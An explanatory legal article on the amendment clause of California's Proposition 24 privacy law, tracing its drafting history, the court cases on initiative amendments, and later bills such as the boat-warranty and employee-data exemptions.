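# The Amendment Clause of California's Proposition 24: How Voters Limited Changes to the Privacy Law

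## Why Mactaggart wanted a law the Legislature could not weaken, 2017 to 2019

In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which regulates how businesses handle personal information. Its amendment clause, Section 25, lets the Legislature change the act by majority vote, but only if the amendments are "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the act. The clause matters because Proposition 24 absorbed the state's earlier privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which lawmakers had been free to rewrite or repeal like any other statute. Supporters call the result a privacy floor, or a one-way ratchet, meaning that lawmakers may strengthen the protection but not weaken it.

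### The constitutional rule

In California, the Legislature can pass a bill and send it to the governor, or voters can pass an initiative statute, an ordinary law (not a constitutional amendment) that its backers put on the ballot by collecting signatures. The Legislature can change its own laws by passing another bill. Under article II, section 10(c) of the state constitution, however, it can amend or repeal an initiative statute only if voters approve the change, unless the initiative itself permits changes without their approval.

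An initiative's drafters can give the Legislature as much room to amend it as they like. They can limit that room by setting the number of votes an amendment needs, by restricting what an amendment may do, or both. SCOCAblog's *How California lives with two legislatures* describes an initiative that let lawmakers add to the rights of crime victims by majority vote but required a three-fourths vote to reduce them. Alastair Mactaggart, the Bay Area real estate developer behind both of California's privacy initiatives, at first relied on both kinds of limit. By 2019 he had given up the high vote threshold and relied almost entirely on restricting what amendments could do.

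### The 2018 initiative and the deal that replaced it

The first initiative would have given consumers a right to learn what personal information a business had collected about them and a right to stop its sale. *The Consumer Right to Privacy Act of 2018* (Mactaggart, 2017), in its October 2017 text, required a two-thirds vote of each house and the governor's signature to amend it. An amendment also had to further the initiative's intent, which Mactaggart defined narrowly as protecting those two rights. A separate sentence let the Legislature impose additional requirements on businesses by simple majority, such as a rule that companies get consumers' consent before collecting or selling their data.

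Lawmakers could strengthen the law without a supermajority, but they would need one for any other change. Those other changes would mostly have been repairs, because an amendment that plainly weakened the law would have failed the purpose test however many votes it got.

The version that went to petition raised the threshold again, to 70 percent. The increase was small, from 27 to 28 of the 40 senators and from 54 to 56 of the 80 Assembly members, but it let 13 senators block even the correction of a drafting mistake. Senator Bob Hertzberg, a Los Angeles Democrat, objected to the requirement. He later took a leading role in the negotiations that persuaded Mactaggart to withdraw the measure, according to CalMatters' *Californians may get to vote on expanded privacy rights*.

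Mactaggart had strong bargaining power. More than 629,000 people had signed the petitions, enough to put the initiative on the November 2018 ballot. By June 28, 2018, his committee, Californians for Consumer Privacy, had raised $3.05 million, 98.4 percent of it from him, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*. The opposing committee had raised $2.15 million from donors including Amazon, AT&T, Comcast, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Verizon and Uber. California lets proponents withdraw an initiative before a deadline in late June, and Mactaggart agreed to do so if the Legislature first passed a similar bill. The Legislature passed the CCPA unanimously, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on June 28.

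The deal spared both sides an expensive campaign, but Mactaggart gave up the initiative's limits on amendment. The CCPA was an ordinary statute, so any later majority could amend it with the governor's signature. IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* reported that August that he and his fellow proponents, Mary Stone Ross and Rick Arney, knew this when they made the trade. (The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.) By then more than 30 industry groups had written to Senator Bill Dodd about changes to the new law. Dodd's bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1121* (2018), became law on September 23. It amended sixteen sections of the CCPA and added one, less than three months after Brown had signed the original and more than a year before consumers could use any of its rights.

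Much of that bill was technical cleanup of a law that legislators had written in a hurry, so it is weak evidence of an attack on the law. It does show how easily they could now change the text. Mactaggart also objected to the deal itself. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that he thought one provision added during the legislative process defeated his original intent. The provision created an exception for "service providers", which allowed online advertising to continue much as before if each company handling a person's data signed a contract describing its work as a service to another company.

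### The 2019 bills

The CCPA was an ordinary statute, so the Legislature could amend it. In the next regular session, members proposed more than a dozen bills to do so, and fewer than half passed both houses, according to AdExchanger's *The privacy advocate that brought you the CCPA*. The proposed changes were not all in the same direction.

AB 873, by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, would have loosened the test for "deidentified" data, meaning data that a business can no longer reasonably tie to a person. The CCPA's rights apply only to personal information, so a looser test would have narrowed all of them. The bill failed in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July.

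The CCPA defined a "consumer" as any California resident, which included a company's own staff and job applicants. AB 25, a bill by Assemblymember Ed Chau, gave most of the data that employers hold about them a one-year exemption from the law. The bill passed, and Proposition 24 later extended the exemption to January 1, 2023.

The Legislature also passed AB 1146, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, which let car makers and dealers keep and exchange vehicle records for warranty repairs and recalls. SB 561, by Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, would have strengthened the CCPA by letting consumers sue over any violation. The existing law allowed suits only over data breaches. The bill stalled in the Senate in May.

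Businesses argued that the law needed repair, and on some points they were right. For example, a car owner who asks a dealer to delete her records probably still wants to hear about a faulty airbag. Jim Halpert, a DLA Piper lawyer who advises companies on data privacy, told KQED that "practical compliance issues" had driven the business community's efforts to amend the law in 2019. He thought Mactaggart's second initiative addressed some of them and called it a step in the right direction. Mactaggart's drafters conceded at least one of the points. They wrote an exception for warranties and recalls into the new initiative and explained in a marginal note that it was there to harmonize with Berman's bill.

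The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in *California's Proposition 24* that the Legislature could repeal or weaken the CCPA at any time. It said that large technology companies and their lobbyists had spent considerable time and money in 2019 trying to weaken the law. Privacy groups had spent heavily to stop them and would have to do so again in every legislative session.

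Describing the CCPA as under siege overstates what the Legislature did in 2019. Courthouse News reported that, after a grueling session, opponents had largely defeated the hostile amendments. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposed 2020 ballot measure would tighten California data privacy law* (2019) reported that none of the bills that reached Governor Gavin Newsom would have made broad changes to the CCPA, and some advocates praised the session for that reason. In CapRadio's *Californians could decide next fall* (2019), Hertzberg similarly said that efforts to expand the law and efforts to weaken it had both failed, and that a few minor things had been fixed.

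EPIC made the better argument for preventing the Legislature from weakening the law, which was that opponents of the CCPA could try every year and needed to succeed only once. A company that loses in one session can return in the next with a narrower bill and a new author, so one successful year for the law's defenders does little to reduce the risk.

### Mactaggart's reasons

Mactaggart drew the same conclusion. "Business and industry looked at this just as a speed bump," he told Courthouse News in 2020. He said he realized this in early 2019, before the Legislature had voted on most of the bills. He decided the law would need "some kind of backstop." In an interview with CNN, he described the new initiative as a moat around the CCPA.

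Mactaggart's fullest explanation is the public letter that Californians for Consumer Privacy released in September 2019, the day he filed the initiative. He wrote that he was going back to the ballot because some of the world's largest companies had "actively and explicitly prioritized weakening the CCPA" and because technology had created new ways to exploit personal data. He said the initiative would create rights over sensitive information such as health and location data, triple the fines for violations involving children, require businesses to disclose more about automated decisions, and set up a new agency to enforce the law. He listed the limit on future amendments last, introducing it with the words "Most importantly".

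In the same passage, he explained why he had abandoned the supermajority. He wrote that amendments would be necessary "given how technically complex and fast-moving this area is". He argued that a simple majority combined with a purpose test "respects the role of the legislature while still providing substantial protections" against attempts to weaken the law.

A purpose test is supposed to sort amendments by what they do, which is a sound idea. A 70 percent rule obstructs useful repairs and harmful exemptions equally, and an industry with enough allies in both parties can sometimes reach 70 percent anyway. But a vote threshold needs little enforcement because anyone can count the votes, whereas people can disagree in good faith about whether a bill furthers privacy. If the Legislature and the governor think it does, someone has to sue to challenge it.

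Hertzberg, who had objected to the 70 percent supermajority rule, now backed the initiative, and the new draft no longer contained that rule. "There is no reason to negotiate," he told CalMatters. "What he is doing is the right thing."

### From the 2017 filing to the November 2019 text

Mactaggart filed three versions of the second initiative in the autumn of 2019. His group circulated an annotated copy of the September text, *The California Privacy Rights and Enforcement Act of 2020*, with 64 numbered margin comments. The drafters used the comments to explain new rights, new definitions and the new agency, but attached none to the amendment section, then numbered 24. The September letter is therefore the best guide to what they meant by that section.

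Mactaggart filed the third version on October 9 and amended it in November. The amended text, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (Mactaggart, 2019), became Proposition 24.

| | October 2017 | September 2019 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in each house | Two-thirds (later 70 percent); majority for added duties on businesses | Majority | Majority |
| What an amendment must further | The rights to learn about data collection and control data sales | The purposes listed in Section 3 | The purposes listed in Section 3 |
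| Stated goal for carrying out the law | None separate from the rights | "Maximizing consumer privacy" | "Strengthening consumer privacy", with attention to business and innovation |
| Explicit words against weakening privacy | None | None | Yes, in Section 3 |

The vote threshold and the basic purpose test stayed the same through the autumn, but the drafters changed Section 3, the purpose section. Because the test refers to that section, changing it alters what the Legislature may do. Under the September draft, officials were to carry out the law with the goal of "maximizing consumer privacy" while minimizing regulations that did not serve that goal. Read strictly, that would have ruled out almost any concession to business, since adding an exemption rarely maximizes privacy. By November the goal was "strengthening" privacy while "giving attention to the impact on business and innovation",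 which gave legislators language in the act to cite when defending a compromise.

But the November text also added a restriction. Two new principles in Section 3 allow for amendments that help businesses or improve the law's operation, provided they "do not compromise or weaken consumer privacy". The September draft had nothing so direct. The revision gave each side something to quote, but the two passages do not fit together well. A bill that eases a burden on business but slightly weakens privacy has some support in the first passage and conflicts with the second.

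Businesses probably influenced the softer wording. In December 2019 the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that works on liability law, wrote to the attorney general to propose a ballot title and referred to the "collegial spirit" of discussions between the proponent and various businesses about changes to the initiative (CJAC, 2019). Over the same weeks, the drafters also softened their account of the 2019 session. In September they had written that businesses "began to try to weaken the law" and cited the dozen-odd bills as proof. In November they wrote that the Legislature had considered many bills, "some of which would have significantly weakened it". The later account is fairer because the bills included Jackson's, which would have strengthened the law, and Berman's, which the drafters had copied.

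Mactaggart made smaller changes to the amendment section. The September draft had expressly allowed lawmakers to update one group of exemptions when the laws behind them became more protective. The November text allowed such updates to any exemption on the list, but only if they met the purpose test. It also let the Legislature respond if a court struck down part of the act or found that federal law displaced it.

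Two other provisions in both drafts did much to protect the law from the Legislature. One voided any conflicting legislation enacted after January 1, 2020, if the initiative passed, so that opponents could not use the months before the election to weaken the CCPA. The other applied the amendment rules to every statute the initiative amended or reenacted, "regardless of whether this Act makes any substantive change thereto". Mactaggart could therefore bring the CCPA, which he had agreed to leave with the Legislature in 2018, under the same rules by reprinting its sections in the initiative, even those he barely changed.

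## What the clause says and how it was disputed in 2020

Section 25 has four subdivisions. The first contains the purpose test, which supporters and opponents of Proposition 24 disputed in 2020. The other three cover agency pay, the reach of the test, and laws that conflict with the act.

### Section 25, part by part

Besides a majority vote and the governor's signature, subdivision (a) requires that an amendment be consistent with the purpose and intent set out in Section 3 and that it further them. A bill that neither harmed nor helped privacy would be consistent with them but arguably would not further them.

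Many of the act's exemptions exist because another law already protects the data, as with credit reports. The same subdivision specifically allows the Legislature to update such an exemption when the other law gets stronger.

Subdivision (a) also covers amendments that respond to a court ruling that part of the act is unconstitutional or that federal law preempts (displaces) it. Micheli (2020), in *How Can Prop. 24 Be Amended?*, published four days after the election, concluded that these amendments must also meet the purpose test. That is the natural reading, because the drafters introduced them with the word "including". But the drafters also wrote that "any further amendments" to them must follow the subdivision, which would be unnecessary if the original amendments already had to. A legislature that needed to narrow the act to satisfy a court might use that wording to argue that its amendment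 doesn't have to meet the purpose test.

Subdivision (b) lets the Legislature raise the pay of the agency's members, by the same majority vote, if it decides that the agency's work requires it. The purpose test does not apply. (The drafters got the name of their own agency wrong here, calling it the California Consumer Privacy Agency.)

Subdivision (c) applies these rules to the reprinted parts of the CCPA, even where the wording stayed the same. Initiatives often reprint a whole section of existing law to change a few words. In a 2018 case that SCOCAblog cites, the California Supreme Court held that the Legislature usually keeps its normal power over the reprinted text, unless that text is integral to what the voters wanted. Subdivision (c) makes it hard to argue that the Legislature kept that power over the reprinted parts of the CCPA.

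Under subdivision (d), the act prevails over conflicting laws enacted after January 1, 2020, which become "null and void upon passage of this act by the voters". A law counts as conflicting unless it is consistent with and furthers the act's purpose.

It is unclear whether (d) also reaches laws passed after the election. The rule that the act prevails has a start date but no end date, so a challenger could invoke it against a bill from 2026 as easily as one from the summer of 2020. The voiding rule suggests otherwise, because it operates at a single moment, and a bill not yet written in November 2020 could not become void then. The definition of conflict is also too broad for a permanent rule. Read literally, it would cover a new fishing law, since fishing laws do not further consumer privacy. The better reading is that (d) dealt with the months before the election and (a) governs laws passed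 afterward.

The answer makes little difference, because the state constitution already protects initiatives from indirect amendment. Courts treat a later law as an amendment if it "prohibits what the initiative authorizes, or authorizes what the initiative prohibits", even if the Legislature puts it in a different part of the code. Lawmakers can still legislate in a "related but distinct area". The wide reading of (d) would matter mainly for laws in such an area, because it would let someone challenge a law that changes nothing in the act.

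### The purpose section

Section 3 opens with the act's main aim, "to further protect consumers' rights, including the constitutional right of privacy". It then lists 23 principles to guide the act's implementation: eight on consumers' rights, seven on businesses' responsibilities and eight on carrying out the law. Most of the dispute was over three principles in the last group.

| Principle | What it calls for | Qualification |
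|---|---|---|
| C(1) | Implementing rights and duties "with the goal of strengthening consumer privacy" | "giving attention to the impact on business and innovation" |
| C(5) | Enabling new products that benefit consumers, and efficient implementation for business | Amendments must not "compromise or weaken consumer privacy" |
| C(6) | Amending the law, "if necessary, to improve its operation" | Amendments must not weaken privacy, and lawmakers should give attention to business and innovation |

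None of these gives businesses a veto. Legislators can give attention to a cost and then impose it anyway.

Section 25 measures amendments against the purpose and intent "as set forth in Section 3", which could mean that section's opening sentence or all 23 principles. If the opening sentence is the test, a bill satisfies Section 25 when it protects consumers better. If each principle is a separate condition, a company could challenge a bill in court by arguing that legislators paid too little attention to innovation. The wording favors the first reading, since the drafters called the opening aim the "purpose and intent" and described the principles as guidance. But it does not settle the question, because they also used "purpose and intent" in principle A(8), on employees.

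### A floor under privacy

Supporters treated the clause's opening sentence as the test of whether an amendment was allowed. On that reading, Californians for Consumer Privacy told voters that lawmakers could strengthen the law but not weaken it. Mactaggart said he wanted to ensure only that lawmakers "can't undo the act", according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. EPIC took no position on the measure but agreed that it would set a floor for privacy protections.

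The campaign also circulated an analysis by David Carrillo, who directed the California Constitution Center at Berkeley Law. Carrillo wrote that the Legislature could require companies to get consent before using data, give consumers a broader right to sue, or strengthen the act's rules against discrimination. Each change would increase protection, and the act did not expressly bar any of them.

"One-way ratchet" is a good description of how the clause treats big changes, but not of how it treats small repairs. A strict ratchet would allow only amendments that strengthen privacy, so it would forbid correcting a cross-reference, which doesn't affect anyone's privacy. Yet C(6) plainly provides for amendments that just make the law work better. A court could reconcile the two by holding that such repairs further the law.

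### An obstacle to stronger laws

Richard Holober, president of the Consumer Federation of California, thought businesses would use the clause against privacy. In an interview with Dunne (2020), a writer for Digital Privacy News, he read C(6) as allowing the Legislature to amend the act if necessary to improve its operation, but not because stronger privacy was desirable as policy. He predicted that any amendment to improve privacy would "immediately be challenged, go to court — and likely get struck down."

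The last part of that prediction is the weakest. C(6) specifies when lawmakers should make operational repairs, but it does not make necessity a condition for every other amendment. Holober's reading would also use a principle that forbids weakening privacy to forbid strengthening it. In Section 29, Mactaggart also instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, made a more careful version of the argument. She told Dunne that businesses could challenge future privacy legislation and that, even if they lost, the prospect of a lawsuit would discourage lawmakers from trying. This is a real drawback of Section 25, which gives companies another claim besides the constitutional ones they can already bring against a privacy law. But a weak claim is less of a deterrent, so how much the clause discourages lawmakers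 depends on how courts read the purpose test.

Opponents also complained that the clause would lock in the act's flaws, such as provisions that let companies charge more to customers who refuse to give up their data. Proponents replied in the official voter guide that the Legislature could pass "stricter prohibitions on companies treating consumers differently for their privacy choices". Experience with similar clauses also suggests that they do not prevent the Legislature from changing a law. SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine* counts more than 200 legislative amendments to the Political Reform Act, a 1974 initiative on campaign money and lobbying that has a similar purpose requirement.

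The clause makes the act's strong provisions harder to undo than the weak ones that worried Holober and Rosenberg. If a protective rule turns out to be expensive and nearly useless, the Legislature may need voters' approval to repeal it.

### How courts test an amendment

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995). In 1988 voters passed Proposition 103, which cut many insurance rates by at least 20 percent and required the state insurance commissioner to approve later rate changes. The Legislature could amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only "to further its purposes". In 1990 lawmakers voted unanimously to exempt surety insurance, which guarantees that another party will pay a debt or meet an obligation. Voter Revolt, the group that had drafted the initiative, joined a pending lawsuit to challenge the exemption.

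Amwest, a surety company, asked the justices to defer to the Legislature, but they did so only in part. Judges presume that the Legislature acted within its authority, and they uphold an amendment if "by any reasonable construction" it furthers the initiative's purposes. But they decide for themselves whether it does. The court feared that if judges simply deferred, people drafting initiatives would stop letting the Legislature amend them, even to correct mistakes.

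Exempting one type of insurance failed this fairly generous test because it furthered neither of the initiative's two major purposes. The justices identified those purposes by looking beyond the initiative's general statement of purpose to its other provisions, its history and the ballot materials. The first was to cut rates for all the insurance covered by the existing regulations, and the second was to replace reliance on competition with prior approval by the commissioner.

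Lawmakers had declared that they were only clarifying the initiative, but the court found nothing to clarify because the initiative already covered surety insurance. Amwest also argued that the exemption would free the commissioner for more important work, but the justices replied that voters had chosen to give the commissioner that work. Surety insurance also made up less than 1 percent of a $26 billion market, so exempting it would barely reduce the commissioner's work.

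The California Court of Appeal's *Foundation for Taxpayer etc. Rights v. Garamendi* (2005) is a closer parallel to the dispute over Proposition 24's business language. Proposition 103 barred car insurers from setting rates based on whether a driver had previously been without insurance. In 2003 the Legislature let insurers give discounts to drivers who had kept continuous coverage with any company. A state actuary explained that drivers who didn't get the discount would pay for it. If an insurer needs $100,000 from 100 drivers and gives 80 of them a 10 percent discount, those 80 pay $900 each and the other 20 must pay $1,400 instead of $1,000.

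The Legislature said the discounts would encourage competition, and Proposition 103 did list a competitive insurance market among its purposes. But the judges struck the law down, holding that lawmakers could not undercut a fundamental purpose of the initiative, fair treatment of previously uninsured drivers, while claiming to further it. By the same reasoning, a bill that weakened privacy could not survive just because it helped innovation. The comparison is imperfect because Proposition 103 also required regulators to ignore competition when deciding whether a rate was excessive, and Proposition 24 has no similar instruction to ignore business. However, C(5) and C(6) of Proposition 24 expressly forbid weakening privacy.

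The same opinion contains some support for Holober's side. The California Court of Appeal wrote that an amendment can further an initiative's purposes and still be invalid "if it violates a specific primary mandate". A company could argue that one of the act's compromises with business is such a mandate.

The California Court of Appeal repeated that warning in *Gardner v. Schwarzenegger* (2009). The case concerned Proposition 36, a 2000 initiative that gave people convicted of drug possession treatment instead of jail. Proposition 36 required amendments to further the act and be consistent with its purposes, requirements much like those in Section 25. In 2006 the Legislature authorized short jail stays for people who violated their probation, including up to 48 hours for a first drug-related violation such as missing treatment.

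About 30 percent of the offenders sent to treatment never started it, and only 34 percent of those who started finished. Lawmakers argued that the change, which allowed a little jail time, would improve both figures. The court asked only whether the change furthered the initiative, and held that jailing people whom Proposition 36 had kept out of jail did not. Rosenberg was right that a lawsuit can come quickly. The plaintiffs sued on the day the governor signed the bill, and a judge blocked it the next day.

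Opponents of Proposition 24 were apparently arguing that an amendment must satisfy every section of an initiative, so Carrillo discussed both appellate decisions in SCOCAblog. He answered that in each case the Legislature had contradicted a primary feature of the law. He also cited a 2019 appellate decision that warned against defining an initiative's purpose so narrowly that each provision becomes a separate purpose. Every amendment changes some provision, so that approach would rule out all amendments.

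Less than four months after the election, the California Supreme Court's *O.G. v. Superior Court* gave his side much stronger support. The case concerned Proposition 57, a 2016 initiative that required prosecutors to start all cases against minors in juvenile court. Its amendment clause, which the California Court of Appeal's *Narith S. v. Superior Court of L.A. Cnty* quotes, is almost the same as Section 25(a). It lets the Legislature amend the act by majority vote, with the governor's signature, if the amendments are "consistent with and further the intent" of the act. Proposition 57 still let prosecutors ask a judge to move some 14- and 15-year-olds to adult court. In 2018 the Legislature ended that practice, with a limited exception.

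Ventura County prosecutors tried to move a 15-year-old accused of two murders to adult court despite the amendment, and a juvenile court agreed with them that the amendment was invalid. A dissent in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Superior Court of Stanislaus Cnty* argued that the amendment could not further the voters' intent because they had meant to preserve the practice it ended. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendment, according to the Central California Appellate Program's *People v. Superior Court (O.G.)*. The Legislature can therefore sometimes go further than an initiative did, even by removing a compromise the voters approved.

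As of December 2026, no court appears to have applied Section 25 to a bill, so predictions about how courts would apply it depend on these cases about insurance, drug treatment and juvenile crime.

### Hypothetical 1: consent before a sale

If the Legislature required businesses to get consumers' consent before selling their data, it would reverse the default under Proposition 24. The measure kept the CCPA's opt-out system, in which a company may sell an adult's data until she tells it to stop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, stayed neutral on the measure partly because it wanted an opt-in system. It argued that most people never change their settings, so an opt-out right does little for them.

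A company challenging the bill would argue that voters chose opt-out, and that this is a specific primary mandate. It could add that, according to the act's findings, advertising-supported services can be "a great model for consumers and businesses alike", and that an opt-in rule would damage them. Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley privacy scholar who supported Proposition 24, told CalMatters that opt-out was "the only workable approach".

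The bill would probably survive this challenge. It would serve the law's main aim by giving consumers more control over their data, and legislators could show attention to business by studying the costs or allowing time to comply. *O.G.* also makes it hard to argue that voters barred changes to the opt-out system merely by keeping it. Voters also had notice that this change was possible, because in the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 24* (2020), the proponents gave "opt-in for use of data" as an example of what the Legislature could add. A company might still defeat the bill on other grounds, such as the First Amendment.

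### Hypothetical 2: a threshold of 500,000 consumers

The act covers a business if it has more than $25 million in annual revenue, makes at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information, or buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year. If the Legislature raised that last number to 500,000, the act would no longer cover smaller companies that handle between 100,000 and 500,000 people's data and make most of their money some other way.

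Its sponsors could reasonably argue that voters evidently accepted exempting some businesses, since Proposition 24 doubled the CCPA's threshold from 50,000 to 100,000. They could also cite C(6), on the impact on business, and say that the agency would do more good by concentrating on large companies.

The bill would probably fail. The California Supreme Court rejected very similar arguments in *Amwest*, where the Legislature also tried to remove part of an industry from a law and the company defended the change as a way to focus the regulator's attention. The fact that voters set the threshold at 100,000 does not authorize the Legislature to raise it to 500,000. Consumers would lose their rights against every company the bill released, and it is hard to see that as anything but weakening privacy. The presumption of validity would not help much, because a court must still be able to reasonably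 see the bill as furthering the act.

A bill that combined both changes would be harder to judge because Section 25 contains no rule for weighing gains in privacy against losses. Its sponsors could say the package improved privacy overall, while a challenger could attack the new threshold separately.

### The campaign and the vote

Voters heard little of this dispute from the official materials. In their ballot argument, the proponents promised to make it "much harder to weaken privacy" while leaving the Legislature free to strengthen it. The opponents attacked the act's substance, including its treatment of workers' data and what they called "pay for privacy". The amendment clause appeared in neither the opponents' argument nor the attorney general's summary. A court that looked to the voter guide for evidence of voters' intent would therefore find only the floor reading.

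Privacy advocates were divided over the rest of the act. Consumer Watchdog and Common Sense Media supported it, while the ACLU of California and Mary Stone Ross, Mactaggart's former ally, opposed it. The large technology companies mostly stayed out of the campaign. CalMatters reported in October that the Internet Association, which represented Facebook, Google and Amazon, had taken no formal position and spent nothing. Ross took this as a sign that the companies secretly liked the measure, though they may have decided that campaigning against privacy was bad politics.

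Mactaggart had given the campaign nearly $5.9 million by late October, while opponents had raised a little over $158,000. On November 3, 2020, Proposition 24 passed by 9,384,625 votes to 7,305,431, with 56.23 percent in favor.

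## Bills to change the privacy law since 2021

Since Proposition 24 passed, California lawmakers have often declared in bills to amend the act that their changes further its purposes. Some cite the amendment clause by number. The law firm Hunton (2022) quoted two bills from February 2022 whose drafters claimed to further the act's purpose and intent "within the meaning of Section 25 of Proposition 24."

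Such a declaration does not settle the question, because judges decide for themselves, as they did in *Amwest*. Lawmakers have also made the same declaration for bills with opposite aims, so at least one of those declarations was probably wrong. They put one in a 2022 bill to keep workers outside most of the privacy law indefinitely and, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1542* (2026), another in a 2026 bill to ban the sale of sensitive data.

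A court might give more weight to findings that explain how a bill helps privacy than to a bare declaration that it does, because the explanation gives the court a reason to uphold the bill.

### A small exemption for boats

Newsom signed AB 335, by Assemblymember Tasha Boerner Horvath, on October 8, 2021. It extended to boats the opt-out exemption that Berman's 2019 bill had created for cars. Under the California Legislature's *AB-335 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2021), a boat dealer and a manufacturer may share an owner's contact details and data about the boat, such as its hull number, for a warranty repair or a recall. The owner cannot opt out of this sharing, but the dealer and manufacturer may not sell the data or use it for anything else.

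On a strict reading of the one-way ratchet, this bill should have failed because boat owners lost a choice they had before. A challenger could also have pointed out that Section 25 specifically mentions updating an exemption only when another law protecting the data has become stronger, which had not happened here. But the drafters introduced that case with the word "including", so they probably meant to allow other changes too.

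There was also a good case for AB 335 on the merits. Voters had approved the same exception for cars in Proposition 24 itself, and C(6) provides for amendments that improve the law's operation. The bill also took little from consumers, since few boat owners would want to block a recall notice. It is a fair example of the repairs Mactaggart had in mind when he gave up the supermajority requirement, but its effect was too small to make it a good guide to how a large exemption would fare.

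### The employee and business-contact exemptions

Lawmakers tried to pass a large exemption the next year. The temporary exemption for workers' data and a similar one for business contacts were due to end on January 1, 2023. Business contacts are people who deal with a company on behalf of another organization, such as a purchasing manager emailing a supplier. Even under the exemptions, employers had to tell workers what data they collected, and workers could sue over data breaches.

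On February 18, 2022, Assemblymember Evan Low introduced two bills to keep both exemptions. AB 2891 would have extended them until 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2871* (2022) would have extended them indefinitely, and Low offered workers no new protection in exchange. A Senate bill, SB 1454, would also have preserved the exemptions.

In *California Privacy Rights Act*, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that lawmakers had never meant "consumer" to include employees. It warned that a worker accused of harassment might demand the deletion of incriminating emails, and that a worker planning to sue might use the right to see her data to get around the rules on pretrial evidence. It also noted that the Labor Code already lets workers see their payroll and personnel records.

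Some of these fears were exaggerated. The act lets businesses exercise or defend legal claims despite its other requirements, which should protect most of the evidence an employer needs. The cost of searching years of email for one employee's name is a more serious objection. But even if the exemptions were good policy, the Legislature did not necessarily have the power to extend them.

### The end date in principle A(8)

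The difficulty was principle A(8) of the purpose section, which states that it is "the purpose and intent of the Act to extend the exemptions" for employee and business-to-business communications "until January 1, 2023." A later date seemed to contradict this text, which a court would use to judge the change.

Privacy World (2022), a law firm's blog, quoted that sentence days after Low introduced his bills. Its lawyers doubted that extending the exemptions would be consistent with the sentence or enhance privacy, especially if the Legislature did nothing else to protect workers. They thought privacy advocates would almost certainly challenge an extension, and advised companies to prepare for the exemptions to end.

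Low's side could answer that voters had extended the exemptions to a certain date without forbidding another extension. It could add that A(8) also calls for protecting workers' privacy while "taking into account the differences" between employment and a consumer's dealings with a business. Privacy World thought this left room for a separate set of rules for workers.

Both answers help to show that an extension could be consistent with the act, but neither shows that it would further the act, which Section 25 also requires. It is hard to describe leaving millions of workers without most of the law's rights for several more years as strengthening consumer privacy. *O.G.* would not have helped much either. In that case, the Legislature removed a compromise to pursue an initiative's main aim more fully, whereas Low's bills would have prolonged a compromise that limited the initiative's main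 aim. AB 2871 was the harder of his two bills to defend, because an exemption with no end date cannot be justified as extra time to write better rules.

### The last-minute version, AB 1102

On August 25, six days before the session ended, Assemblymember Ken Cooley proposed a bill that offered workers more. It would have replaced the text of AB 1102, a bill about medical advice by telephone, with an extension of both exemptions to January 1, 2025 and some temporary limits on monitoring workers.

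The California Legislature's *Amendments to Assembly Bill No. 1102* (2022) opened with findings that read as if they were written for the state's defense in court. The Legislature argued that workers deserved privacy protections suited to employment, that lawmakers needed more time to write them, and that the exemptions were consistent with the act because A(8) recognized that employment was different. The drafters repeated A(8)'s language on that point almost word for word but left out its sentence about January 1, 2023.

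The monitoring limits would have applied to employers with at least 100 workers. Those employers could not have collected personal information about what workers did while off duty, away from the premises and not working, or gathered data solely to identify people organizing a union. The state's labor agency could have imposed penalties of $100 to $7,500 per violation.

| | If the exemptions expired | Under the AB 1102 proposal |
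|---|---|---|
| Workers' rights to see, correct and delete their data | From January 1, 2023 | From January 1, 2025 |
| The same rights for business contacts | From January 1, 2023 | From January 1, 2025 |
| Limits on monitoring workers off duty | The privacy law's general limits on collecting data | A specific ban for larger employers, with exceptions, until January 1, 2026 |

The ban's wide exceptions would still have let an employer collect off-duty data with the worker's consent, or if the data related to workers' "health, safety, security, or wellbeing". The second exception could have covered a good deal of monitoring.

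AB 1102 gave workers something new compared with the law in August 2022, when the exemptions were still in force, but it took away more than it gave compared with the law due to take effect four months later. The later law is the better baseline for judging whether the bill furthered the act, because voters had chosen the date on which the exemptions would end. The case for extending the business-contact exemption was especially weak, since the bill's monitoring limits did nothing for those contacts. Friel, Dull and Massachi (2022) wrote in *HR and B-to-B Data Compliance Deadline Looming* that Cooley had dropped business contacts from the proposal to address the constitutional problem, but the August 25 text extended both exemptions.

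### Why the exemptions expired

The session closed on August 31 without the Legislature passing any of these proposals. Cooley's findings show that constitutional doubt affected the drafting, but it is less clear that this doubt defeated the bills. Lawmakers could have passed an extension and left the courts to decide its validity, and companies would have benefited until a judge blocked it.

Lack of time is enough to explain why Cooley's version failed. California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so he had about three days to negotiate any changes. But lack of time does not explain why Low's bills failed, since they had been before the Legislature since February.

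Labor's bargaining position probably mattered too. If nothing passed, workers would gain the act's full rights in January, so unions had little reason to accept an extension without substantial new protections. CalChamber later wrote that the expiration date was meant to get the parties to resume negotiations, and that no solution had emerged. AB 1102's findings also described ongoing talks. These accounts are good evidence of a stalemate, but they do not prove that union opposition caused the bills to fail.

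The expiration date was a major reason the exemptions ended. In 2020 the Legislature had unanimously passed an extension of the same exemptions in case Proposition 24 failed, according to CalChamber, so lawmakers had no fixed objection to extending them. By 2022 employers needed a new bill to keep the exemptions, which would otherwise expire without any action by workers. Section 25 made the employers' task harder by giving opponents plausible grounds to sue, but the bills might well have failed without it.

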